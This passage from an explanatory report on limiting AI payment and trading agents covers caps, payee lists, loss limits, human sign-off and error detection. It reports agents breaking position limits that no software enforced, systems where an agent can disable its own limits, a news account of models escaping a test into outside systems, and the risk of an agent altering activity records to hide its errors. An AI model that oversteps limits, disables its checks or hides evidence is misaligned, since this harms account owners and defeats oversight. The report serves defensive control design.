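for any sequence of requests. With a total of €10,000 per day, the agent above could lose about €30,000 in three days instead of €300,000. The guarantee covers one budget period at a time, so an agent could spend €10,000 just before midnight and another €10,000 just after. Counting the total over the previous 24 hours closes that gap.

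### Caps on amounts and counts

A cap can fail when the check and the payment use different units. Suppose the bank in the loan example stores its 5,000-euro limit as 500,000 cents. A loan recorded as 400,000 cents passes the check, but if the payout software reads that number as whole euros, the bank pays out 400,000 euros. The bank should therefore apply the cap to the final payment order, in the currency and unit that the payment system will use. *ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of limits on batches of payments, expresses every amount in a batch in the smallest unit of a single currency.

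A single cap for all payments has to be high enough for the largest genuine one, so it is loose for the rest. Meridian could instead set a cap for each supplier, such as 100,000 rupees for Northstar and 5,000 for its stationery supplier.

Caps on individual payments don't stop many small errors from adding up. *SoK* (2026), a review of blockchain payments between agents, notes that payments can each satisfy the rules but together exceed what the owner intended. *Token Budgets* (2026), which catalogues 63 cases of AI agents overrunning their budgets, recommends both a spending cap at the provider and a separate limit on each agent.

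To enforce a cumulative cap, the software has to add each new payment to the total before releasing it. If it checks only whether the agent has already reached its limit, an agent that has spent €9,900 of €10,000 can still make a payment of €5,000. The software also has to add up a file of 300 transfers before releasing it, because *Agent Contracts* (2026), a framework for limiting agents' use of resources, applies its hard limits between actions and cannot interrupt a single call to a model.

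The guarantee in *APEX* also assumes that no amount is negative. *Concordat* (2026) reports that an early version of its software toolkit for agents broke this assumption. When an agent handed work to another, it passed on part of its budget, and passing on a negative amount increased its own allowance. The same version also ignored an exhausted dollar budget, and the next release fixed both faults. A payment system that records credit notes as negative payments could have a similar problem, since each misread credit note would free up money for more spending.

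Letting one agent pass part of its budget to another is still a good idea if the amount is deducted from the first agent's allowance. Otherwise, ten agents with a cap of €10,000 each can spend €100,000 between them. The running total must also carry over when the system restarts or permissions are renewed, and Zheng and colleagues warn that reissuing an agent's credentials must not refill its allowance. Even if the total is kept correctly, a few wrong payments can use up the day's budget and leave genuine suppliers waiting.

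Limiting the number of actions is sometimes better than limiting the amount. Zheng and colleagues give the example of four payments of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units. The payer has approved an alternative recipient for each but will allow only one change. Suppose the 12-unit payment should change. A cap on the total sent to alternative recipients must then be at least 12 units. An agent that is wrong about which payment to change could send 12 units to the old recipient and all three smaller payments to the alternatives, so that all 24 units go to the wrong recipients. If the software instead permits only one payment to an alternative recipient, the worst case is 16 units, with 12 going to the old recipient and 4 to a wrong alternative. When all the payments are the same size, the two limits give the same worst case.

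### Permitted payees and products

Software that checks each payment against a list of permitted payees can prevent payments to strangers. *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) tested this with 14 models acting as payment agents for a simulated bank, using messages from a public competition in which people had tried to get such an agent to misdirect money. In the three settings with payee lists, agents without this separate check paid someone who was not on the list in 140 of 76,842 runs. With the check, this happened in none of 69,297 runs.

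Uchibeke cautiously puts the failure rate below 0.38% per session, applying the 3/n rule to the 790 separate sessions that produced the 69,297 clean runs. Applying the rule to individual runs would suggest a rate below 0.005%, but many runs reused messages from the same person. Uchibeke's company makes the system tested, although the result is unsurprising for software that compares each payee with a short list.

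The list did not show whether anyone was owed the money. With the outside check in place, 25,370 payments still went through, and the study does not assess whether they were legitimate. A misreading can similarly send a payment meant for Northstar to another supplier on Meridian's list. This is usually less serious than paying a stranger, because Meridian knows the supplier and can ask for the money back. The list should contain account numbers as well as names, and the agent should not be able to edit it.

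Firms can restrict which products an agent may trade, for example by letting it buy shares but not sell options. Some brokers allow agents to trade options only in combinations with a limited loss. Whether a combination qualifies depends on all its parts, so a list of permitted products may not be enough.

### Limiting the maximum loss

In the options trade described earlier, an agent sells a put with a $100 strike price and buys a protective put with a $95 strike price, collecting a net $1 per share. The table shows the profit or loss on one 100-share contract at different share prices at expiration. For simplicity, both columns assume the agent collects $1 per share, although it would collect somewhat more without the protective put.

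| Share price at expiry | With the protective put | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| $100 or more | +$100 | +$100 |
| $97 | −$200 | −$200 |
| $95 | −$400 | −$400 |
| $80 | −$400 | −$1,900 |
| $0 | −$400 | −$9,900 |

The two trades' results differ only if the share price falls below $95, so an agent could trade without protection for months before the difference became apparent. Both trades bet that the price will not fall, involve selling one contract and may oblige the agent to buy $10,000 worth of shares. A cap of one contract or $10,000 in value would therefore allow both, whereas a $500 cap on the maximum loss would allow only the protected trade.

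Software can calculate this maximum loss exactly. The result at expiry changes in a straight line between the agreed prices of the options, so the software needs to check only a share price of zero, each agreed price, and whether losses keep growing above the highest one. Losses keep growing if the agent sells a call, which gives someone else the right to buy shares from it, without owning the shares or a protective call. Because a share price has no ceiling, the possible loss is then unlimited, even if the number of contracts is capped.

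The system needs a cap on cumulative losses as well as on the loss per trade. Twenty-five protected trades could together lose $10,000 in a market crash, slightly more than one unprotected trade. The two halves of a trade may also go through at different times, leaving the agent briefly unprotected. Wang and Saxena recommend calculating the maximum loss for each half as well as for the whole. But applying a $500 cap strictly to each half would block even the protected trade, because the put it sells could lose $9,900 on its own. One project in their survey avoids the unprotected period by submitting both halves as a single order.

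### The survey of options agents

Wang and Saxena's survey covers 26 systems published by brokers, software developers and academics. Of the 22 that can place orders, 10 enforce a pre-trade limit outside the model, but only 4 calculate and enforce a maximum loss. Thirteen of the 26 can incur unbounded losses. Limits matter more because most of the 26 can trade without human approval and none verifies its text sources or market data.

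| Group | Systems | Can place orders | Enforce a pre-trade limit outside the model | Can reach unbounded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brokers' interfaces for agents | 8 | 8 | 3 | 6 |
| More popular open-source projects | 7 | 7 | 1 | 5 |
| Less popular projects, chosen for variety | 9 | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Academic systems | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The figure of 10 out of 22 probably makes the field look safer than it is. Six of the 10 are less popular projects that Wang and Saxena selected to cover a range of designs. Among the brokers' interfaces and the more popular projects, only 4 of 15 enforce such a limit. Wang and Saxena also count mandatory human approval as a limit. Four of the 13 systems with unbounded loss qualify, but three do so by requiring a person to approve every order, which doesn't cap what an approved order can lose.

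The survey scores documented designs rather than live deployments, so it counts a documented safeguard even if a firm has switched it off and leaves out any that are undocumented. One researcher did the original scoring, AI tools helped with later additions, and no second person checked the scores for consistency. Wang and Saxena found no public report of a loss caused by an autonomous options agent. Their results therefore show what the designs permit, but not how often something goes wrong.

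### Limits the agent can change

In seven more of the systems that can place orders, the agent can clear or disable the limit. One open-source project keeps all its limits in a settings object that the agent can overwrite. The broker tastytrade requires a trial run before each order, but the agent that requests the trial can also use the resulting token to place the order. The trial run catches some careless mistakes but is not an independent check. Another broker, Webull, has written limits on order size and value, but its software never applies them to options.

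A limit that exists only in the model's instructions is weaker still. In *ComboShoppingBench* (2026), shopping agents kept to a stated maximum in 85% of their answers. Ling, Han and Wang (2026), in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, found much greater variation when eight models managed simulated investments with position-size limits that no outside software enforced. When the models had a target for returns and nobody asked them to break a rule, two exceeded the limit in more than 90% of the cases in which they acted, and two others did so in more than 30%. None exceeded it when a user explicitly asked them to. A firm that tests an agent only by asking it to break its limits could therefore wrongly conclude that it will keep to them.

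### Read-only access, time limits and separation

An agent with read-only access can look at accounts and documents but cannot move money. Citigroup, for example, allows customers' own agents some read-only access through approved providers, according to IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*. A read-only agent can still misread a balance and lead a person or another program to make a bad payment. The restriction also offers little protection if the agent can find a password that grants wider access.

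Time limits reduce the number of actions an agent can take before someone checks its work. At 20 payments a minute, an agent can make 1,200 in an hour, so a fast agent also needs a limit on its number of actions. *Agent Contracts* checks the elapsed time before each action, so an action already under way can run past the limit. If the agent stops halfway through a batch, the next session may pay the same invoices again unless it has a reliable record of the payments already made.

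The permission itself can also have a time limit. If the agent's authority to pay the Northstar invoice expires on the due date, a forgotten copy of the instruction can't trigger a payment three months later.

Separation keeps the agent away from the systems that make payments. Meridian's agent might be allowed only to add proposals to a queue, while other software applies the limits and makes the payments. This doesn't help if that software pays every proposal without checking it against the limits, or if the agent can reach the bank another way.

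A firm can also give the agent its own account with a small balance, which acts as a cumulative cap. The brokerage Robinhood uses dedicated accounts for agents. Wang and Saxena advise counting borrowed money toward the cap and never letting the account draw on the owner's main account. Incoming money can also weaken this protection, as it did for Lobstar Wilde, whose wallet had received tokens worth far more than its original funding.

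### Limits in use at banks

State Bank of India, the country's largest lender, uses AI to process cheques of up to ₹10,000 with practically no human involvement. According to Business Standard's *SBI uses AI to underwrite nearly ₹1 trillion in MSME loans* (2026), these cheques make up about a quarter of the bank's total number. The system reads each cheque and checks the mandatory fields and compliance requirements. A separate risk unit reviews a sample of the processed cheques for errors and decides whether the models need more training.

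Business Standard doesn't give the sample size, but a simple calculation shows how the limit and the review work together. Suppose reviewers check 1% of cheques at random and recognise every error they see. On average, 100 misread cheques will go through before one turns up in the sample. If no error costs more than ₹10,000, the average loss by then is at most

₹10,000 × 100 = ₹1 million.

This holds for any error rate. Rarer errors take longer to find, but the expected number of misread cheques before the bank finds one is the same. Reviewing 2% would halve the bound. The loss will be larger if reviews take days or if the bank keeps processing cheques after it finds a fault.

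The limit on automatic processing is better at preventing overpayments than underpayments. If the system reads a ₹90,000 cheque as ₹9,000 and uses that figure to decide whether the limit applies, the cheque will qualify for automatic processing and the recipient will get ₹81,000 too little. The risk unit should look for this kind of misreading in particular.

US banks have been tightening the limits on their AI agents. In November 2026, Hindustan Times reported that several large and mid-sized banks had reviewed their controls after OpenAI models escaped a test in July and broke into outside systems. Banks are restricting how long agents can work, how much they can do and which credentials and systems they can use. They are also separating agents from critical systems and preventing them from accessing passwords and activity records. An agent that could alter those records might hide evidence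 of its errors.

The account relies on unnamed banking and industry sources and gives no figures for these limits. A one-hour limit on working time would offer very different protection from a one-week limit. The sources said no bank had yet been affected by such an incident, so the changes are a precaution, and there is no evidence yet of how much they help.

### The cost in lost automation

State Bank of India's limit excludes about three-quarters of its cheques from automatic processing. A higher limit would save more work but put more money at risk. Suppose a firm makes 5,000 payments a day and reviews every payment above its limit, at a cost of €4 per review.

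| Cap | Payments reviewed each day | Cost of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| €1,000 | 1,000 | €4,000 |
| €5,000 | 250 | €1,000 |

Raising the cap from €1,000 to €5,000 saves €3,000 a day and lets another 750 payments through without review. If a misreading in this range typically loses €2,500 and reviewers catch 70% of errors, then under the escalation rule the higher cap saves money on average when the system misreads less than 4 / (0.7 × 2,500), or about 0.23%, of these payments. To show that the error rate is this low, the firm needs about 1,300 cases from this range with no misreadings. The largest possible loss per payment also rises fivefold, which may matter more to a small firm than the average.

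Limiting how much work an agent may do can also reduce how many tasks it completes. In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026), agents solved between 63.0% and 82.4% of programming tasks, depending on how much text their cap allowed them to process. Telling them the size of an enforced budget helped no more than adding a sentence with no useful content. A bank can't assume that telling an agent about a limit will make it plan its work well around that limit.

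Other restrictions are less disruptive. A payee list causes little delay at a firm that rarely changes suppliers, and requiring protection on options trades affects only customers who want to trade without it.

Limits reduce how much banks can automate, which gives banks a reason to loosen them over time. EdexLive's *Banking jobs pivot* reports that State Bank of India's chairman has said all its cheque processing is moving to AI, so the ₹10,000 limit may not last. The bank is also raising the limit on small-business loans that its automated system can approve. Business Standard's *SBI to increase lending under 'MSME Dream' to ₹50 crore* (2026) reports that this limit was due to rise from ₹50 million to ₹100 million by the end of November 2026 and to ₹500 million by March 2027. Less than 0.5% of these loans by value have gone bad, compared with more than 1.5% of the bank's small-business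 loans overall.

That is a reason to consider a higher limit, but the programme began only in December 2023, and many of its loans may be too new for borrowers to have defaulted. One failed loan at the new maximum could also cost as much as ten at the old one. The bank planned to pilot the largest loans from 30 November and offer them at every branch about four months later, before many borrowers will have had time to default.

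## Human sign-off

Meridian's restrictions let through the misread payment of 77,522.50 rupees to Northstar, but anyone who compares it with the invoice can see that the second digit should be a 1. Sign-off gives a person the chance to catch the error and refuse the payment.

### What a reviewer needs

Suppose the approval screen shows only the agent's summary: Northstar Components, 77,522.50 rupees, due 17 November, for sensor modules and calibration. Nothing in it looks wrong, but it doesn't match the invoice. Even a careful reviewer can't find the error without the invoice. They can only judge whether the payment seems plausible, which a range check does with less effort. Asking the agent to explain itself won't help much either, because its explanation will probably rely on the same wrong number.

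The screen should therefore show the original beside the AI's reading, ideally with an image of the exact line the number came from. A page reference is a poor substitute because it helps only if the reviewer looks up the page, and a model can attach one to a wrong value. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025), researchers took data that people had extracted from ten publications and deliberately swapped entries between columns and between rows, which made 40 cells wrong. They then asked a language model to check the data. The model noticed none of the swaps and cited page numbers in support of the wrong cells.

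People can usually spot a wrong input when they can compare it with the correct data. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, a research note for the FCA, asked 8,860 British adults to accept or challenge five loan decisions by an algorithm. In one case, the algorithm had refused a loan because its data included a debt collection account that the applicant did not have. Participants could see the applicant's true profile and the algorithm's data, and more than 90% challenged the refusal. Two other refusals came from faulty reasoning, which participants could not check against the profile. At most 77% of any group challenged one of these, and at most 51% challenged the other. The participants were consumers rather than bank staff. Every group had the true profile, so the experiment doesn't show how many would have missed the wrong data without it.

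The rule that stopped a payment shows reviewers where to look, but a reviewer checking a changed account number may overlook the amount. A firm could have reviewers confirm the payee, account, currency and amount of every escalated payment, whichever rule stopped it.

Reviewers need enough time before signing off, and they should not lose out by refusing. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied a Chinese lender whose loan officers make the final decision after an AI recommendation. Officers added less to profits when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, and late on Fridays, when they might be trying to meet weekly targets. In July 2024 the lender began explicitly counting defaults in officers' evaluations. Most of these pressures then did less harm, although the pressure from colleagues' numbers did not ease. Fatigue and complex applications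 did more harm than before, perhaps because the new policy demanded more thought. Better incentives therefore don't make up for an excessive workload.

### Four ways to arrange approval

Firms can ask for approval of every case, only those above a threshold, or a sample. They can also require two people to approve the same case.

| Arrangement | Errors it can stop | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
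| Approval of every case | Any error a reviewer can recognise | Errors in routine cases, when reviewers are tired or rushed |
| Approval above a threshold | Large payments with a wrong payee or amount | Many small errors, and large amounts misread as small ones |
| Sampled review | Repeated errors, after one appears in the sample | A single costly error outside the sample |
| Dual approval | Errors that only one of the two people would miss | Errors that the screen hides from both |

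Having staff approve all 5,000 payments a day, at six minutes each, would take 500 hours of review, or more than 60 full-time staff. A firm with six reviewers has about 35 seconds per payment, which gives them time to glance at a summary but hardly enough to compare four fields with an invoice.

A threshold reduces the workload but, as with stop points, the amount alone is a poor guide to what an error could cost.

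A firm can use sampling to measure how well the system is working, but sampling protects few individual payments. As in the cheque example, many errors can go through before one turns up in the sample, and even more can if reviewers miss some of the errors they see. Sampling suits small, recoverable payments but works badly for a transfer that could ruin the firm.

The benefit of dual approval depends on how independently the two people check. If each catches 70% of errors independently, both will miss 9%. But if the second person trusts the first and catches only 30% of the errors that remain, 21% get through. Having the second person type the amount from the invoice before seeing the first person's entry can help keep the checks separate.

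Under the maker-checker rule, one employee enters an invoice and a second approves it. The employee who enters it has usually read it. If an AI agent takes over the entry and the checker still approves from a summary, nobody at the firm has read the invoice. This is easy to overlook because the approval step is still in place.

### Citigroup's $81 trillion credit and the Revlon payment

Two errors at Citigroup show how several people can approve the same mistake. Both were errors of manual processing rather than of AI.

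In March 2024 a sanctions screen blocked four payments totalling $280 to a customer's escrow account in Brazil. Staff quickly cleared them, but the payments remained stuck in the system. The bank's technology team told a payments employee to enter them manually on a rarely used backup screen, where the amount field was pre-filled with 15 zeros. The employee was supposed to delete the zeros but didn't. A second official, assigned to check the transaction, also missed the error, and in April the bank credited the customer's account with $81 trillion.

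A third employee found the error 90 minutes after the credit posted, and the bank reversed it several hours later. This employee had noticed a problem with the bank's account balances, which the first two had not been looking at. The Irish Times' *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280*, a reprint of a Financial Times report, says no money left the bank. Citigroup said its other controls would have stopped any from leaving. Almost any limit on the amount field would have stopped the entry itself.

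This was an extreme case, but the bank made other large errors. An internal report listed 10 near misses of $1 billion or more in 2024 and 13 the year before. In a near miss, the bank processed the wrong amount but recovered the money.

The bank had more trouble recovering its money in the Revlon case. In August 2020 it was handling a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon and meant to send the lenders $7.8 million in interest. Instead it sent them about $900 million, which included the loan's principal. According to Judge Jesse Furman's trial judgment, *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2021), to pay only the interest, staff had to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the loan, then divert the principal to an internal account. The software's manual required them to set three fields to that account, but they set only one. The person who entered the payment, the person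 who checked it and the senior manager who gave final approval all believed that one was enough.

The software warned the approvers that funds would leave the bank, but it gave no amount. They expected the interest to leave, so the warning fitted their mistaken belief. A screen showing the total about to leave beside the $7.8 million interest bill would have exposed the error. A fourth approver with the same training and screen might also have missed it.

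Banking Dive reported that some lenders returned about $385 million, but ten asset managers refused. Furman ruled that they could keep $504 million, partly because they had no reason to suspect that such a sophisticated bank had sent so much money by accident. An appeals court overturned that ruling in September 2022, more than two years after the payment (Mayer Brown, 2022).

In one Citigroup case, the approvers looked at the same screen, and in the other they had the same misunderstanding. Both can happen when people review an AI agent's work. If the agent's summary wrongly describes a payment as interest only, everyone who reads it starts with the same mistaken idea.

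### How often reviewers catch AI errors

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, ran an experiment that closely resembles human review of AI-extracted figures. They asked 2,784 online workers in the United States to check ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table had one figure above it for a given year and category of emissions, supposedly extracted by an AI. The researchers had written the figures themselves and planted errors of the kinds they had seen in the output of language models.

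| Planted error | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 82% |
| A real figure from the wrong year or category | About 77% |
| A figure that broke one of the task's written rules | 31% |

Even with the original table on the screen, participants missed about one in five of the simpler errors. They missed most errors of the third type, which required understanding what the figure should include, although the rules were at the bottom of every screen. Only 21% accepted a correct figure that looked wrong, because doing so required knowing about two ways to measure emissions from electricity. An experienced accountant would probably do better, but a clerk who checks loan files against an unfamiliar policy might not.

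Half of the participants had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a figure. They rejected fewer figures and missed more errors than the others, but they raised fewer false alarms, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% compared with 66%). Missing an error in a payment usually costs more than rechecking a correct invoice, so rejecting a figure should take as little effort as approving it. The reviewer can hold the payment with one click and leave the correction to someone else.

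A £0.75 bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference. People with unfavourable views of AI caught more errors than enthusiasts, but they also rejected more correct figures. Only 1,230 participants answered the survey about their views, and a bank would be unwise to choose reviewers on that basis alone.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes research in which people's first experiences with a system strongly shape how they use it later. Beck and colleagues found no such effect. Participants who began with three wrong figures did no better on the next seven than those who began with three correct ones. Three errors may be too few to make people suspicious, or the tables may have been difficult enough to keep everyone's attention.

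**Rare errors.** These catch rates are probably higher than they would be in live reviews, because four of the last seven figures were wrong, while a payments clerk may see one misread invoice in 200. In a simulated baggage search, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found that people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Reading invoices is quite a different task, so the exact figures don't apply, but the basic difficulty does, because people who almost never find anything tend to stop looking sooner.

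In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 assessments, they followed the advice and moved their estimate across a 25% threshold. This corrected an error in 29 cases and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one in 38, or about 7% of all assessments. Because that total includes assessments where the AI was right, the rate was higher among those where it was wrong. Time pressure didn't change how often experts abandoned a correct judgement, but their estimates were further from the truth when they did. The sample was too small for more than descriptive statistics.

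Belton and colleagues varied how much they explained to participants about an algorithm. Some saw only a list of the data available to it, while others got more detail about how it used the data. The most detailed explanation included the exact decision rule. Participants who saw that version detected wrong data at the same rate as those who saw only the list, about 92%, but they were less likely to challenge the two cases of faulty reasoning. The share who did so was 59% instead of 77% in one case and 31% instead of 51% in the other. Yet they were slightly more confident that they could challenge a wrong decision. Belton and colleagues suggest that people may have checked whether the algorithm had followed its rule instead of asking whether the rule made sense. A bank therefore can't judge its approval screen by asking reviewers whether they find it helpful.

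Professionals may be less prone to automation bias than online workers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of the bias in nine studies and none in four others. All four tested experts on tasks that matched their own work, while many of the nine used online workers with little stake in the result. The few studies that found the bias in experts doing realistic work had much weaker evidence of it. But the Citigroup approvers were doing their own jobs with real money and still missed the error.

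The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested 1,411 finance and recruitment professionals in Italy and Germany, about half of them from banking (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each chose between two applicants for a loan or a job, 12 times. The applicants were real people who had taken part in an earlier stage. Those in the lending version had received a small sum, which the researchers tripled, and had decided how much of it to pay back.

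One group of professionals made its choices without AI. A second had an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had one that used both and strongly favoured men. The professionals followed the biased AI as readily as the fair one, although the researchers had warned them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. With the biased AI, their choices shifted against women and Italians.

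The professionals did not follow either AI very closely, although this looks like automation bias. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals were averse to algorithms and often overrode the AI to suit their own preferences. A high override rate therefore does not prove that review is good, because people can reject many recommendations without rejecting the ones they should. In follow-up interviews, participants asked for guidance on when to override an AI and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

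### Where people and AI do better together

The most encouraging result comes from a field experiment on lending by Tian Lu of Arizona State University. In the university's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu reports that loan evaluators working with an algorithm outperformed both evaluators and the algorithm working alone. The algorithm was already very accurate, so the improvement came from the few cases in which people corrected its errors.

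Some evaluators could see which factors had influenced the algorithm most. They didn't override it much more often than the others, but they chose better cases to override, usually ones where the factors seemed to contradict each other. The team rejected fewer good borrowers without approving many more bad ones. Too much disagreement made decisions worse. The interview doesn't give the number of evaluators or the size of the improvement, so it is hard to say how much a bank would gain.

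Lu's finding seems to conflict with that of Belton and colleagues, who found that more explanation made people worse at spotting faulty reasoning. An explanation is most useful when the reviewer has something to check it against, which may explain the difference. Lu's evaluators were professionals who could compare the algorithm's factors with their own view of the borrower, while the consumers in the Belton study had little information beyond the rule itself.

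In *Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025), 150 loan specialists reviewed simplified versions of real applications and tried to approve only the loans that borrowers had repaid on time. Some had no AI, some saw an AI's numerical risk score, and some saw only whether the score was above a threshold. With the threshold at 50%, the yes-or-no signal made specialists 4 percentage points more accurate than the full score did and 6 points more accurate than no AI did. They were also about 7% faster than those with the full score.

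The combination beat people working alone but probably didn't beat the AI. The 4-point gain closed 40% of the gap between the specialists with the full score and an ideal decision-maker, leaving about 6 points. In this experiment, the specialists' own judgements added no useful information to the AI's score, so an ideal decision-maker would follow the AI.

The yes-or-no signal works by making people follow the AI more consistently, which helps when the AI has read the application correctly. If it has confused monthly income with annual income, reviewers will approve or refuse the wrong loans more consistently. A bank that adopts such a signal should keep a separate check on the data behind it.

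Chen and colleagues studied a Chinese lender whose AI uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to lend, how much and at what interest rate. A loan officer then talks to the applicant for about half an hour and makes the final decision. Among loans approved in 2024, the officers' changes increased profit in 52% of cases but reduced it on average by about 0.5% of the amount lent. The data cover only approved loans, so they leave out any losses the officers avoided by refusing applications that the AI had recommended.

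Officers did better when they used information the model lacked, such as whether a borrower's family would help with repayments or why the borrower was involved in a lawsuit. They did worse on complex applications and, to a smaller extent, when they were likely to be tired. A reviewer checking for misreadings can gain a similar advantage by looking at the original document, which may contain information missing from the AI's record.

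### Measuring whether sign-off works

A firm can plant errors to measure how many its reviewers catch, as Beck and colleagues did. The firm takes an invoice it has already paid correctly, changes one field in the AI's reading and puts the case in the normal queue. Reviewers should know that the queue contains test cases, but not which ones. If someone approves a test payment, the payment system must cancel it automatically.

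The test cases should include all the important kinds of misreading, since a reviewer who catches four out of five wrong digits may still miss most errors of interpretation. Some cases should contain no error, so that the firm can count how often reviewers refuse sign-off needlessly. The firm should then tell reviewers which errors they missed, which gives them some of the feedback that the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment wanted.

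Suppose reviewers catch 48 of 60 planted errors. Their catch rate is 80%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 88%. The firm can use this rate to estimate how many real errors got through. If the same reviewers stopped r real errors and their catch rate is q, the total number of errors was about

r / q.

With 12 real errors stopped, the total number of real errors is about 12 / 0.8 = 15, so the firm probably paid about three wrong invoices. This estimate will be too low if the planted errors are easier to spot than the real ones. Planting errors may also make reviewers more alert, because errors become less rare in their queue. This helps while the firm continues the tests, but the measured catch rate may fall if it stops.

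A reviewer who approves nearly everything may be missing errors, depending on how common errors are in the cases reviewed. If the AI misreads only 0.1% of unflagged invoices, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of them and be almost impossible to distinguish from someone who approves everything. But in the earlier example of an automatic check, about 17% of the flagged invoices were misread. A perfect reviewer would stop about 33 out of 200 of these, so a reviewer who has approved 198 is missing nearly all the errors.

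Review times are useful mainly for identifying reviews that were too fast to be real checks. Nobody can compare an account number and three other fields with an invoice in two seconds. But longer reviews aren't necessarily better. Participants in Beck and colleagues' experiment spent an average of 55 seconds both on the figures they judged correctly and on those they got wrong. If a firm sets a minimum time, reviewers may wait it out before clicking.

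### The cost of review and where to spend it

Human oversight can cost far more than the AI itself. McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026) estimates that oversight accounts for 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service agent, compared with 20% to 25% for tokens, the units of text that AI providers charge for. McKinsey doesn't say how many banks or agents it examined, so the figures are only an indication. If they are roughly right, halving oversight would reduce variable costs by more than a third, while halving the price of tokens would reduce them by about a tenth.

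Automation can still save money when people review some of the cases. McKinsey expects risk specialists and other experts to review 10% to 20% of cases when AI agents help open accounts for new customers. In its illustrative example, the total cost of opening an account still falls from $50–$150 to $10–$30.

*Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (2025) also suggests how much work firms could avoid. A language model made about 7,000 checks on 200 applications, or about 35 per application. Of these, 76% needed no human intervention, because the result was either correct or obviously wrong, such as a misplaced digit. That leaves about eight checks per application for a person. The researchers sorted the results after establishing which were correct, but a firm has to decide which checks a person can skip before it knows that, so it will save less.

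The main argument for requiring fewer approvals is that reviewers have limited attention. Suppose a team has 50 hours a day to review 5,000 payments. It can spend 36 seconds on each payment and catch, say, 30% of the errors. Or it can spend six minutes on each of the 500 riskiest payments and catch 80% of the errors in those. If the riskiest payments contain 70% of all errors, the second approach catches 56% of the total, nearly twice as many in the same time. It is better as long as those 500 payments contain more than 37.5% of the errors. If the firm is bad at identifying risky payments, spreading the reviews more widely is safer.

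In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB argues that whether an action needs human approval should depend on its risk, judged by much the same factors as in SAFR. Pan would ask a person to judge a suspected fraud, a rejected loan or a large transfer to a new recipient, but would let an agent assemble documents alone. MongoDB sells software to firms that build such agents, so it has an interest in their wider use. But Pan accepts that an approval may be worth keeping for audit or accountability even if it rarely changes anything, provided the bank can explain which risk it controls.

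Human checks can also save more than they cost even if they rarely change the outcome. Suppose a firm confirms 2,000 changes of bank details a year by phone, at €10 each. If this prevents one €60,000 fraud every two years, the firm spends €20,000 a year to save an average of €30,000, even though only one call in 4,000 changes the outcome. Requiring approval can also deter fraud. An employee who knows that someone else will review a payment may never try to send it to a friend, and the number of refusals won't include these cases.

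Before removing an approval step that almost never leads to a refusal, a firm should plant errors in some cases to find out whether real errors are rare or reviewers are missing them. If reviewers catch most of the planted errors and refuse almost nothing else, the AI and the earlier checks are probably working well. The firm can then try reviewing only a random tenth of cases, if the possible loss on each case is small. If reviewers miss most of the planted errors, the firm should first try giving them the original documents and more time, because the refusal rate may be low only because their screen doesn't show what they need to spot an error.

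## Detection, shutdown and recovery after an error

Even good reviewers approve some wrong payments, and other payments go out without review. The final cost of these errors depends largely on how soon the firm notices them and how much of the money it can recover.

### Finding errors after the payment

Reconciliation compares two records that should agree. If Meridian's ledger shows a payment of 71,522.50 rupees to Northstar and the bank statement shows 7,152,250, the decimal point was lost between the ledger and the bank. But if the agent misread the invoice as 77,522.50, the ledger and the bank statement will both show that amount. Northstar's monthly statement would expose this error by showing a credit of 6,000 rupees. A firm should therefore reconcile its payments with at least one record that its own system did not write.

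The speed of detection matters too. A Citigroup employee found the $81 trillion entry 90 minutes after it posted, which was soon enough because no money had left. *Real-Time Balance Reconciliation and Enhanced Internal Control Required for Virtual Asset Exchanges* (2026), from South Korea's financial regulator, the Financial Services Commission, reports that three of the country's five main cryptocurrency exchanges compared customers' balances with the coins in their wallets every 24 hours. The commission now wants a comparison every five minutes and an automatic halt when the gap is large.

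Some errors produce no mismatch, so firms also need to reread a sample of documents, as State Bank of India does with its cheques. The second reader should work from the original page without seeing the first reading.

A change in the pattern of decisions can also reveal a fault. Suppose a process reads 10,000 invoices a day, and automatic checks normally flag about 340 of them. Random variation would usually keep the daily count within about 36 of that number. If the misreading rate doubles from 0.5% to 1%, the checks might flag another 39 invoices, which could be mistaken for normal variation. Over five days, the excess would reach about 190, compared with normal variation of about 80, so somebody should notice it.

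Counting flagged invoices by supplier reveals errors sooner. A supplier that sends 20 invoices a day would normally have less than one flagged, so ten in a day would stand out at once. Errors that the checks miss won't show up in these counts, so the firm has to look for them in other figures, such as the average payment to each supplier or the share of loans refused.

### What the firm can take back

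On 6 February 2026, an employee of Bithumb, a South Korean exchange, was entering prizes worth a total of about 620,000 won ($400) for 249 customers. The employee entered the unit as bitcoin instead of won, and the exchange credited the customers with 620,000 bitcoins, nominally worth about 64 trillion won. An AI system that confuses cents with euros makes the same kind of error.

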